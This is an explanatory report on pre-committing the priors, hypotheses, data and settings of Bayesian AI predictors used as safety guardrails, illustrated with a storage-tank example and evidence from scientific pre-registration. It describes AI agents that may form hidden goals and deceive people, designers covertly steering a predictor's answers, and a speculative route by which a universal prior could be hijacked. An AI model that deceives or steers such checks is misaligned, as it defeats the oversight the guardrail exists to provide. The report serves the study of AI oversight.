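# Committing in Advance to the Priors and Hypotheses of AI Predictors

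## Why a predictor's prior matters, and what committing to it means

A Bayesian predictor is an AI system that only takes questions and returns probabilities. It starts with a set of possible explanations of the world, each with a weight, and adjusts the weights using data. The starting weights are its *prior*. Somebody has to choose them, and that choice can change the answers even when every later calculation is correct. Committing to a prior in advance means fixing it before anyone knows which questions the predictor will get, in a form that outsiders can check later. The idea comes from scientists, who file study plans before they have results, and from cryptographers, who publish short values that bind them to a document they haven't yet revealed.

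### One tank and three priors

Suppose the operator of a chemical plant wants to know how likely a storage tank is to fail within ten years. The regulator lets a tank stay in service only if that probability is below 2%. Ten-year records exist for 20 comparable tanks, none of which failed.

Write θ for the unknown chance that a tank of this kind fails within ten years. Each possible value of θ is a hypothesis. The *hypothesis space* is the set of explanations the predictor is able to consider, which here means every number between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives the weight that each hypothesis should carry once the data are in:

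P(θ | data) = P(θ) × P(data | θ) / P(data)

P(θ) is the prior. P(data | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of getting exactly these records if θ were the true failure rate. P(data) is the same for every hypothesis and only rescales the weights to add up to one. The left side is the *posterior*.

The likelihood of 20 tanks without a failure is (1 − θ)^20, which is 0.82 for a failure rate of 1%, 0.36 for 5% and 0.12 for 10%. So the records are only weak evidence against high rates, because a type of tank with a 5% failure rate would still produce such a record more than a third of the time.

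Statisticians often use a Beta distribution as the prior. It has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Multiplying this density by the likelihood adds 20 to b. One can think of a and b as the numbers of imaginary failures and survivals that the predictor counts before seeing any real records. The probability that the next tank fails is the posterior mean, a/(a + b + 20).

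| Prior | Before any data | After 20 tanks, no failures | After 2,000 tanks, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.8% | 0.05% |

Beta(1, 1) treats all failure rates as equally likely. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is a common default that puts more weight near 0 and near 1. Beta(1, 99) would suit an engineer who remembers about one failure per hundred in similar equipment. A competent person could defend any of them, but the tank misses the 2% limit under Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) and meets it under Beta(1, 99). Because Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1%, the tank passes under it before any inspection. The tank needs 25 clean records to get below the limit under Beta(0.5, 0.5), and 49 under Beta(1, 1).

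With 2,000 clean records, the disagreement disappears. Making this tank miss the limit would then take a prior like Beta(41, 1), equivalent to 41 imaginary failures and one imaginary survival, which no reviewer would accept. The less data there is, the less slanted a prior has to be to change the answer, and the harder the slant is to notice. Unfortunately, many of the questions for which people most want a trustworthy predictor concern rare disasters or things nobody has tried before, where there is little data.

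A bad choice of hypotheses can do more damage than a bad choice of prior weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this tank comes from a batch with bad welds, that such tanks fail 30% of the time, and that all the recorded tanks come from other batches. A predictor that considers the batch, and otherwise uses Beta(1, 99), gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.8%, or about 3.8%, while one that cannot consider it gives 0.8%. More records of the same sort do not close the gap: after 2,000 of them, the figures are about 3% and 0.05%. Leaving out a hypothesis is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

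*Covert steering* means choosing a prior, hypothesis space or dataset so that the correctly calculated posterior favours the chooser's aims. Someone who checks the arithmetic afterwards will find no errors.

### The Scientist AI design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a Bayesian predictor called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, leads the work. He and his colleagues worry that capable AI agents, which act in the world to reach goals, may pick up goals that nobody gave them and deceive people to protect those goals. Their proposed substitute has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over the theories in proportion to their posterior weight. One planned use is as a guardrail. When an AI agent proposes an action, the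 predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the surrounding system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The tank with its 2% limit is a small guardrail of this kind.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the design its mathematical form a year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor, Q, works on natural-language statements that are either true or false. They start with a prior, P₀, over causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others. Conditioning this prior on a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior, Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ), and training pushes Q towards Pₙ.

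The records need some preparation. If an inspector writes that a tank is sound, the dataset records that the inspector wrote it. Whether the tank is sound becomes a hidden variable that the predictor has to infer. This is meant to keep the predictor from repeating what people tend to say.

Nobody can average over every explanation of a dataset, so the design adds an Explainer, a kind of *hypothesis generator*. For a given question, it proposes a small set of relevant statements, such as "the welds in this batch are faulty". Q assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over the result. The formal prior gives every causal model some positive weight, which in principle rules out the zero that spoiled the tank example. In practice, though, an explanation that the Explainer never proposes may count for very little in the answer. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge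 a related problem, which is that training can miss whole regions of good theories. They suggest supplying all existing human theories as candidates so that at least those are not missed.

### A unique answer, given the prior

The safety case for Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI depends on the claim that its training objectives have a single best solution, the posterior. To act on a goal, a system needs more than one answer to choose from. Ordinary training allows this because many explanations fit the same data equally well, and a network isn't penalized for putting all its confidence in one of them. A system with a hidden goal could therefore settle on whichever answer served that goal. A network that reached the posterior could give only one answer to each question, so it couldn't select an alternative "intended to influence the world". More computing power should bring the network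 closer to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will only ever approximate it, and they treat the remaining errors as a separate research problem.

But the posterior is unique only for a given prior. The 2025 proposal defines it as the one distribution proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the prior is part of the definition. The 2026 version says more explicitly that the answer is unique given P₀, Dₙ and the question, provided the prior does not rule out the data and the question's premises altogether. A different P₀ can give a different answer. For the tank, the answer is 4.5% under Beta(1, 1) and 0.8% under Beta(1, 99), and a perfectly trained predictor would return either one equally accurately, depending on its prior.

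If the argument works, the network has no room for choice, but the people who pick the prior and the data still do. This is not a mistake in the argument, which was about goals that arise during training. But it means that showing the predictor has no hidden goals does not show that its predictions are free of them.

Even a prior based on a general principle depends on the designer's choices. The 2025 proposal uses description length, a version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. The number of bits depends on "some chosen language". If a designer gives one mechanism a short word that saves ten bits, every theory that uses the word once becomes 1,024 times more probable relative to theories that do not. A language with a brief term for a sound weld and only a long paraphrase for a cracked one would bias the tank estimate before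 any data came in. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open, along with whether the Bayesian formalism is agnostic enough about the choice of theories in the first place.

### The neutrality assumption

In the passage of their 2026 paper on what they do not establish, Bengio and colleagues list as "a separate concern" that someone might engineer the prior, or the collection of data, so that the posterior steers deployment towards harm. A neutral choice of both is one of the four ingredients of their safety case. They intend the prior to be broad and neutral, and offer a description-length prior as an example. They also require that nobody has curated the data adversarially. They think such curation would be hard to do and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave such attacks out of scope.

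This assumption matters more than its short treatment suggests. The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. A predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of some named harm by more than a set amount, where the probabilities come from Pₙ. So if a slanted prior makes tank failures look too rare, a predictor that approves bad tanks can count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth. A symmetry condition they impose on training is likewise neutral only up to the prior.

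They reply that, under a broad prior, the mechanisms that could sustain a difficult and harmful plan should take up only a small part of the space of models. They add that if an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by querying the predictor's explanations of the data. Both points have some force against a malicious agent that appears in the posterior by chance, but they do little against Beta(1, 99), a prior somebody chose because they liked the number. A predictor with that prior would explain that tanks like this one seldom fail. An honest engineer with the same prior would report the same thing, and the posterior contains no malicious agent for a query to find.

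### Pre-registration and commitment

In *pre-registration*, a researcher files a dated plan with a registry before anyone knows the results. The plan covers the hypothesis, the data to collect and the analysis to run, so that readers can later compare it with what the researcher reported. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how language models comply with policies, defines a registration strictly, as a timestamped record that a third party can verify nobody altered afterwards. The study fixed its own forecasts in the analysis code before the runs, but it had no such record, so it presents them only as stated predictions. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), on AI-assisted social science, notes that researchers find voluntary commitments hard to sustain, and describes a research system that enforces some of these commitments in software. For example, the lead researcher cannot see any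 estimates until after choosing the research question.

In cryptography, a *commitment* is a short published value that binds its maker to one document, which can stay secret at first. *Opening* the commitment means revealing the document so that anyone can check it against the value. The main component is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. AI forecasters already use this technique. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark built on prediction markets, each AI agent must, before a deadline, submit a fingerprint of its forecasts combined with a secret random value, so the agents cannot copy one another. After the deadline, each agent reveals its forecasts, and a program recomputes the fingerprint to see whether it matches.

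That arrangement fixes answers to questions that are already known. A predictor that will face unknown questions needs a commitment that covers whatever produces its answers. A *committed predictor* is one whose prior, hypothesis generator, data, code and weights are all covered by a commitment made before the questions are known.

A search of research preprints found no complete scheme of this kind, though one may exist in company documents or other sources the search did not cover. Bengio and colleagues hold the dataset fixed during a training run but propose no way to make the choice of prior or data public and binding. The closest example is an ordinary experiment. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws, registered its random seeds, training scripts, analysis script and decision rule in a public registry, with a fingerprint of the file,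 before taking any of the measurements in question. These steps provide much of what a committed predictor would need, but the study applied them to a single experiment, while a predictor has to keep answering questions that nobody has written yet.

### Changing the prior and anticipating the question

A dishonest designer can go about covert steering in two ways, and a commitment treats them very differently.

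Suppose a designer working for the plant operator publishes a commitment on Monday to a predictor with the prior Beta(1, 1). On Thursday the question about the tank arrives, and the predictor's answer is 4.5%. Her client is unhappy, so she swaps in Beta(1, 99) and reports 0.8%. When an auditor has the commitment opened, it contains Beta(1, 1), and recomputing the answer gives 4.5%, which reveals the swap. Without the commitment, the auditor would have had no grounds to object, because 0.8% is the correct posterior for a reasonable prior.

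Now suppose she knows on Monday that tank operators will be her main customers, and commits to Beta(1, 99) from the start. Every check succeeds. The record proves that she chose the prior before the question came, but not why she chose it. If anything, the commitment helps her, because she can now cite it as evidence of good faith.

The better this second designer can foresee the questions, the less committing in advance helps against her. If anyone can put questions to the predictor, a general tilt towards low failure rates will also lower estimates she would rather keep high, such as the failure rate of a competitor's tanks. She can avoid that with a special rule for her client's tanks, but anyone to whom the commitment is opened can then read the rule. The rule is less likely to be noticed if the record stays secret, or if the prior is encoded in the weights of a trained network rather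 than written as a formula. Committing in advance also does little if she helps write the questions.

Some components can be set by a rule instead of chosen by hand. *TypedCSIP* computes its random seeds by a published rule from the fingerprint of an earlier registration, so any reviewer can rerun the rule and get the same list. This works because there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. Priors do differ in merit, and one drawn at random could easily be a bad one, so somebody still has to choose the prior and give reasons.

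## Writing down everything that fixes the answers

A commitment binds the designer only to what the committed file contains. If the file fixes the prior but not the random seed, she can keep the prior and try seeds until she likes the answer. A record is complete when someone else can recompute the answer from the record and the question, without asking the designer for anything. It must therefore include much more than the prior, and some of the less obvious items can change an estimate just as much.

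### The prior and the scale it is on

To record a prior, the designer needs to give its formula, its parameters and the quantity it describes. The quantity is the easiest to forget. Suppose she wants to express no opinion about the tank. She could choose any of three priors that people could describe as uniform. If she treats every ten-year failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), the estimate after 20 clean records is 4.5%. If she treats every order of magnitude from one in ten thousand up to one as equally likely, rates between 0.1% and 1% get as much weight as rates between 10% and 100%. The same records then give 0.8%, and the tank passes. If she treats every *annual* failure rate as equally likely, she gives the tank a 91% chance of failing within ten years before seeing any data, which she surely didn't intend.

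A prior meant to carry little or no information can imply something unintended once someone transforms the parameter, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) points out in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The agency therefore wants the parameterization stated explicitly, along with any priors it induces on other quantities of interest.

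### Code lengths as prior weights

When a predictor has to weigh theories of every kind, nobody can write a Beta distribution for each one. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* applies the description-length prior to hypotheses written as computer programs, giving each a weight proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most one, so they can be rescaled into probabilities.

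Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the tank: its welds are sound and such tanks fail 1% of the time, or its welds are flawed and such tanks fail 10% of the time. The prior odds between the hypotheses are 2 to the power of their difference in length.

| Bits for sound welds | Bits for flawed welds | Prior odds, sound to flawed | Estimate after 20 clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 2.2% |
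| 10 | 20 | 1,024 to 1 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 9.9% |

Each clean record multiplies the odds that the welds are sound by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so 20 of them multiply the odds by only 6.7. Bringing the last row back to even odds would take 73 clean records.

The designer can shorten one description without making the others noticeably longer. The weights can add up to at most one, and shortening a description from 20 bits to 10 raises its weight from about a millionth to about a thousandth. A reviewer who looks at the other hypotheses will therefore see almost no change.

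The vocabulary can have the same effect. Bengio expects theories that people already hold to get higher priors than new ones, because the predictor can describe a known theory by its place in an encyclopedia. In a library of about a million entries, a reference takes 20 bits, while spelling the theory out might take hundreds. He presents this as an advantage because it makes the predictor less likely to overlook what people already know. But it also makes the library part of the prior. If someone adds a report on how reliable a certain kind of weld is, every hypothesis that relies on the report can be described in fewer bits. So the record must include the exact edition of the library as well as the grammar of the language.

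It also has to fix how the system measures L. No program can find the shortest description of every hypothesis in a general programming language, so a real predictor has to use the shortest one it has found. Searching harder for a short description of a favoured hypothesis would raise that hypothesis's prior.

### Why the invariance theorem does not help with one question

There is a well-known argument that the choice of language hardly matters. A universal language is one in which people can write any program that a computer could run. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found what became known as the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

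|L_A(h) − L_B(h)| ≤ c

where L is the length of the shortest description. The reason is that anyone can turn a description in B into a description in A by putting a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length whatever h is. Before rescaling, the weights that the two languages give to a hypothesis can therefore differ by a factor of at most 2^c. With enough data, the evidence outweighs any fixed factor.

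The amount of data needed depends on c, which the theorem does not limit. A translator of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of program text, very short for real programming languages, but it allows a factor of 2^1000. Each clean tank record supplies about 0.14 bits of evidence for a failure rate of 1% over one of 10%. The plant's 20 records supply fewer than 3 bits, and outweighing 1,000 bits would take about 7,300 records.

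A designer can even build a universal language around one answer. She takes any universal language and adds a rule that the single bit 0 stands for "the welds are sound", while a 1 means that an ordinary description follows. The new language can still express every program, and every other hypothesis takes just one extra bit. But if both hypotheses about the tank took 20 bits before, the odds have now moved from even to about a million to one in favor of sound welds. The theorem still holds, because its constant is large enough to allow this shift. It is therefore reassuring about a long series of predictions, such as the next million characters of a text, but offers almost no reassurance about one tank with 20 records.

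People can publish a prior in one line without knowing what is in it, so even a designer with no favourite answer may get a prior she didn't intend. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, that some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses a universal simplicity prior to make important decisions. They could then make an easily described part of their universe reproduce that person's data, except when a wrong prediction would serve them. The intended hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. The beings' version may need fewer bits, because they can concentrate on data that matter for decisions. The argument is speculative, and a predictor with limited computing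 power may never find such programs.

### Explanations that the generator never proposes

Leaving the batch with bad welds out of the hypothesis space lowered the tank's estimate from about 3.8% to 0.8%. A generator that samples its proposals, as the trained Explainer network in Scientist AI does, can leave the batch out by chance. If it proposes the batch in 1% of its draws and makes 20 draws per question, the chance that the batch never comes up is 0.99^20, or 82%. In those runs the predictor returns something close to 0.8%, much as if the batch had a prior near zero, even though a reader who inspects the written prior will see a fair 10%.

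With 300 draws, the chance that the explanation is missing from the batch falls to 5%. The sampling temperature, which controls how heavily sampling is weighted towards the generator's likeliest proposals, also affects which explanations appear. Halving it makes an explanation that was fifty times less likely than the likeliest one 2,500 times less likely. So the record needs to include the generator's weights, its instructions, the number of draws and the temperature.

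Bengio considers omissions of this kind more serious than wrong hypotheses or slightly inaccurate probabilities. A wrong hypothesis that predicts harm makes the system too cautious, and more training can correct small inaccuracies. But a plausible hypothesis to which the network assigns a very low probability will hardly ever appear among its samples, so sampling does not reveal that it is missing. He would supply published theories and also draw some hypotheses from a more exploratory generator. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the system can return the statements it considered along with its answer. An auditor who already suspects the welds can then see that they are missing from the list of statements, but the list will look sensible to an auditor who hasn't thought of them.

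### The data, their labels and the data model

The record has to identify the dataset and the rule for including data in it. If a 21st tank failed and someone excluded it as not comparable, the estimate under Beta(1, 1) is 4.5% when it should be 8.7%.

Labels matter even when the dataset is complete. Bengio and colleagues record most sources as claims and reserve factual statements for direct measurements, completed computations and proven results. They give requirements for the labelling software but no finished algorithm, so whoever writes it will have to decide how to tell a measurement from a claim. Suppose the 20 clean records are operators' reports, and operators leave out half of all failures. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, treating the reports as measurements gives a failure probability of 4.5%, while treating them as claims and accounting for the underreporting gives 9.1%.

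The data model, which specifies how probable the data would be under each hypothesis, also needs to be written down. The calculations so far have assumed that the tanks fail independently. If all 20 came from one production run and would all fail or all survive together, they would count as a single record, and the estimate would be 33%. The statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that fixing a valid data model in advance is as critical as justifying the prior.

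### Training, seeds and rounding

A network trained towards the posterior can give very different answers from one trained to fit the same records as closely as possible. If none of 20 tanks has failed, the best-fitting failure rate is zero, so a predictor that keeps only the best fit would put the tank's probability of failure at zero.

The argument that only one posterior is correct applies to the end point of training, but real training stops earlier. If the estimate for the tank varies between 1.7% and 2.5% over the last few days, a designer who sees it can stop training when it reaches 1.7%. To prevent this, the designer can record in advance when training will stop, either after a fixed number of steps or at a target error on data unrelated to the question.

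Choosing the random seed gives her another chance to get a passing result. Suppose the exact posterior probability is 2.2%, and the predictor estimates it by simulating 1,000 tanks and counting the failures. About 30% of seeds will produce an estimate below the 2% limit. If she tries five seeds, she has an 83% chance of finding at least one that passes the tank. She can prevent this by fixing the seed in the record, or by fixing a rule for computing it, as the *TypedCSIP* study did.

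Numerical precision usually matters little, but rounding can produce a prior of exactly zero. In the standard 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is 2^(−24). A program that stores the weights 2^(−L) directly in this format therefore assigns zero to every hypothesis that takes more than 24 bits to describe, and no amount of data can raise its probability above zero. With 64-bit numbers the cutoff is 1,074 bits, which a detailed theory could easily exceed. Storing the logarithms of the weights avoids the problem. Other rounding differences rarely matter unless an estimate is very close to the limit, but the record should specify whether the system rounds the estimate before or after comparing it with the limit.

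### Question wording and withheld answers

The designer can't list future questions in the record, but can fix the rules for turning them into a form the predictor can process. "Will the tank fail?" doesn't specify what counts as failure. If three of the 20 tanks had minor leaks, counting leaks as failures raises the estimate under Beta(1, 1) from 4.5% to 18%. Bengio and colleagues' predictor also takes a context, which is a set of statements to assume when answering. Adding "the tank passed its last inspection" to the context changes the question, although the reported answer may look the same.

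*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an earlier study that tried to predict how widely people would share a social media post. When the model predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, it was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts get that many. When it predicted the number of re-posts, it explained only about 35% of the variation. Both versions used the same dataset and model specification, so a researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and never mention the second.

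Withholding answers also needs a rule. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a threshold, α, compared with giving no answer. If release would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so the system releases the prediction when α is 1 and withholds it when α is 0.5. A designer who can adjust α afterwards can decide which answers the public sees. Suppose the predictor gives 1.5% for six of an operator's tanks and 3% for the other four. If the designer withholds the four, the published average is 1.5% instead of 2.1%. The record should also specify what happens when the predictor gives no answer. If the regulator lets a tank stay in service in that case, withholding an answer has the same effect for the operator as a pass.

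### A two-phase template from predictive modelling

Hofman and colleagues have designed a form that covers many of these items for predictive modelling, in which researchers train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. The researcher fills in phase A before any training, recording the research question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the training and test data, any filtering, the measures of success and the simpler models to compare against. She fills in phase B after training but before testing, recording the method, its settings and random seed, whether she has already looked at the test data, any secondary analyses and any changes to phase A.

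They illustrate the form with the task of predicting which passengers survived the *Titanic*. In phase A, the imaginary researcher plans to use all 11 available features, with an automatic procedure to select among them. She will drop passengers with missing values, set aside a random 20% of cases for the test, and compare her model with a logistic regression. In phase B, she reports a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with 100 trees and a seed of 42. Under changes, she reports dropping sex and age. A reader might well question that choice, and the form makes it visible. The example also shows how easily a plan can leave room for choice, because the entry for measures of success lists alternatives joined by "or", and a researcher who filed it could still pick whichever looked best.

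The team then watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions on a different task, predicting teenage depression from survey answers. They had shuffled the outcome columns in the data the students saw beforehand, so the students could study each variable without learning which ones predicted depression. Several students had to be reminded that the form was for an exact plan, not a list of options. One considered registering two ways of filling in missing values. Another registered the mean, later decided the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the form. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. But when the researchers asked what they would do if the test results were disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which would spoil the test unless they reported it. Six students from one university aren't enough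 to show how common this is. Still, all of them had just had the procedure explained to them, so a form alone probably won't stop people from reusing test data if they don't see the point of the procedure. The sessions also don't show whether researchers with more at stake follow their registered plans.

Two phases suit a predictor well, because the designer can write down the prior, the language and the rules for data before training, and add the finished weights afterwards, before the first question arrives. A committed predictor also has to fix the type of model in phase A. Hofman and colleagues leave it out of that phase, because the test on unseen data gives a fair measure of performance whichever type the researcher uses. For the tank, no such test is possible until ten years have passed, and by then the regulator will have made the decision.

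### Discussing the prior before a drug trial

Unlike a form, drug regulation involves a second party who can object. Under FDA's draft guidance, a company that wants to use a Bayesian analysis should specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol. It should send everything relevant to the agency at the design stage, early enough for the agency to give feedback before the trial begins. These are recommendations, not legal requirements.

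The guidance is most demanding when the prior borrows from earlier studies. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that FDA approved in 2022, borrowed by formally including data from a smaller earlier trial. A company that borrows should describe every outside source it used and every source it excluded, with reasons, and explain how it avoided selecting favourable evidence. FDA adds that it can help to settle the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the earlier trials. For analyses that rely on random sampling, the company should specify the number of iterations and other settings in advance and report the random seeds afterwards.

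FDA also wants companies to quantify how much influence the prior has. A common measure is the effective sample size, the number of patients who would provide as much information as the prior does. For the tank, Beta(1, 1) provides as much information as 2 tanks and Beta(1, 99) as much as 100, five times as many as the operator has records for. This lets a regulator who knows nothing about Beta distributions ask what evidence justifies the prior.

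FDA announced the draft in January 2026 and labels it "Not for implementation" on its website. In June, *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still described it as a draft, and no final version appears to have followed. For medical devices, FDA (2010) issued final guidance on Bayesian statistics nearly four years after the first draft.

Gelman and colleagues welcome the new draft but worry that companies could use a favourable prior to bring in optimistic assumptions. They propose that the company state the prior clearly and that readers be able to assess its influence on the result. A slant is easier for a regulator to spot in a trial, because there is one main question and everyone knows which answer the company wants. Reviewers of a general predictor would have to look for slants in many directions without knowing which questions will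 matter.

### A record for the tank predictor

The record below is for a small predictor that answers questions about storage tanks. Its designer uses a formula instead of a trained network, so she can state some items in a few words. The committed answer for the tank is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.83%, or 3.75%, which exceeds the 2% limit. The last column gives the estimate that would result from changing only that entry.

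| Item | Entry | Estimate after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chance that the tank ruptures within ten years of 1 January 2027; minor leaks do not count | 6.0% if leaks count and three of the 20 tanks had one |
| Prior | Beta(1, 99) on the ten-year failure rate of ordinary tanks, from an engineer's memory of about one failure per hundred; worth 100 tanks | 7.1% with Beta(1, 1) |
| Hypothesis space | Ordinary tank, or tank from the batch with bad welds; the batch has a prior of 10% and a failure rate of 30% | 0.8% without the batch |
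| Language | Formulas written out in full; description length plays no part | About 30% if the batch costs 10 bits and an ordinary tank 20 |
| Generator | None; the program considers both hypotheses for every question | About 0.8% in 82% of runs, with 20 draws and a 1% chance of proposing the batch |
| Dataset | All 20 tanks of the same steel and size in the regulator's register with ten-year records, none from the bad batch; no exclusions | 4.5% with one more tank, which failed |
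| Labels | Ruptures confirmed by the regulator's own inspectors, treated as measurements | 3.8% if the records are operators' claims and half of all failures go unreported |
| Data model | Ordinary tanks fail independently of one another | 3.9% if the 20 tanks count as one |
| Objective and stopping rule | Exact posterior mean; no training | 0% if the program reports the single most probable failure rate |
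| Seed | None; no step is random | Varies from run to run if the program simulates tanks |
| Precision | 64-bit numbers; the program compares the estimate with the limit before rounding | No visible change in 32-bit |
| Withheld answers | No answer for other steels or sizes; the operator publishes the number of non-answers, and the regulator treats each as a fail | No estimate, and the tank stays in service, if this steel is off the list and a non-answer counts as a pass |
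| Questions already seen | None, but the designer expects most questions to come from tank operators | |
| Changes since the first version | Prior for the bad batch raised from 5% to 10% after the regulator's comments | 2.3% with the original 5% |

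## Making the record binding: what pre-registration in science has achieved

The designer could fill in every row of the tank record and then ignore it. The record restrains her only if somebody would notice a departure from it and could respond. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on when a registered plan restrains the people who wrote it.

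Pre-registration should reduce false positives because it limits researchers' freedom to choose which outcome to report. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures 12 outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the researchers have to name a single outcome beforehand, the chance is 5%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the actual chance with 12 outcomes is lower than 46%, but researchers may still be tempted to report whichever one looks significant. Someone who picks the tank's prior after hearing the question has the same freedom, and can choose a prior that gives the answer they want without relying on chance.

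### Fewer successes after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, which is the main measure a trial is designed to test. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

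Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin point out that without a declared primary outcome, almost half of these trials might have been able to report a success, and the old and new success rates could have looked similar.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, and nearly all trials of this size get published, so neither placebo use nor selective publication explains it. But ordinary heart care improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. NHLBI staff were also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

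Their tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Many of these teams must have registered after their trials had begun. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes once the results came in, but it can't have influenced how they designed the trials.

Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement, the Registered Report. The researcher submits the question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before collecting data, and reviewers can demand changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researcher follows the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and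 44% of the Registered Reports.

The fixed plan may account for only part of that difference. Journals prefer positive results, so a guarantee of publication would bring more null results into print even if no researcher had adjusted an analysis. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they consider doubtful. The guarantee is still worth copying. A regulator could agree, before anyone asks about a particular tank, to act on the committed predictor's answer, whatever it is. Otherwise an operator who dislikes the answer can try another predictor and leave the first result unreported.

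Neither comparison assigned registration at random, so the researchers who registered may simply have been more careful. A rule that requires everyone to register removes that problem, though other things can change at the same time as the rule. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors. But Fang and Humphreys (2015) found no change in how published results clustered around the cutoffs for significance after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom's result is more relevant to the tank, because the main worry there is a designer with a paying client.

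### Registering with and without an analysis plan

Pre-registering a study normally includes filing an analysis plan in psychology, but often doesn't in economics. The American Economic Association's registry requires only a few details, makes the plan optional and does not vet the plans that researchers upload. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore study registration separately from analysis plans in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the studies before the trial ended, 44 of them with a plan.

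They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means reworking an analysis until its result becomes significant. One of their methods, the caliper test, compares the number of results just above the cutoff for significance with the number just below it. The two counts should be about equal unless something is pushing results over the cutoff. Among results near the cutoff, those from registered trials were about 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than those from unregistered trials, a difference that chance could easily produce. Within the registered group, though, results from trials with a plan were about 10 points less likely to be significant than results from trials without one.

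A second method estimates how many times more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. A value of 1 would mean no bias.

| Trials | Articles | Publication advantage of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Registered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Registered, without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Registered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

The evidence does not firmly establish that a plan works and registration alone doesn't. In the caliper test, trials with a plan did not do better than unregistered trials by a statistically significant margin. Much of the contrast between registered trials with and without a plan comes from those without one, which look worse than average. Brodeur and colleagues raise the possibility that some researchers register to impress readers and leave out the plan to keep their options open, but they can't test it. The 10-point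 difference appears at the 5% cutoff but not at the 10% one. The team had not registered this part of the analysis and label it exploratory. They add that the correlation might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, since people who write plans voluntarily may differ from people who have to.

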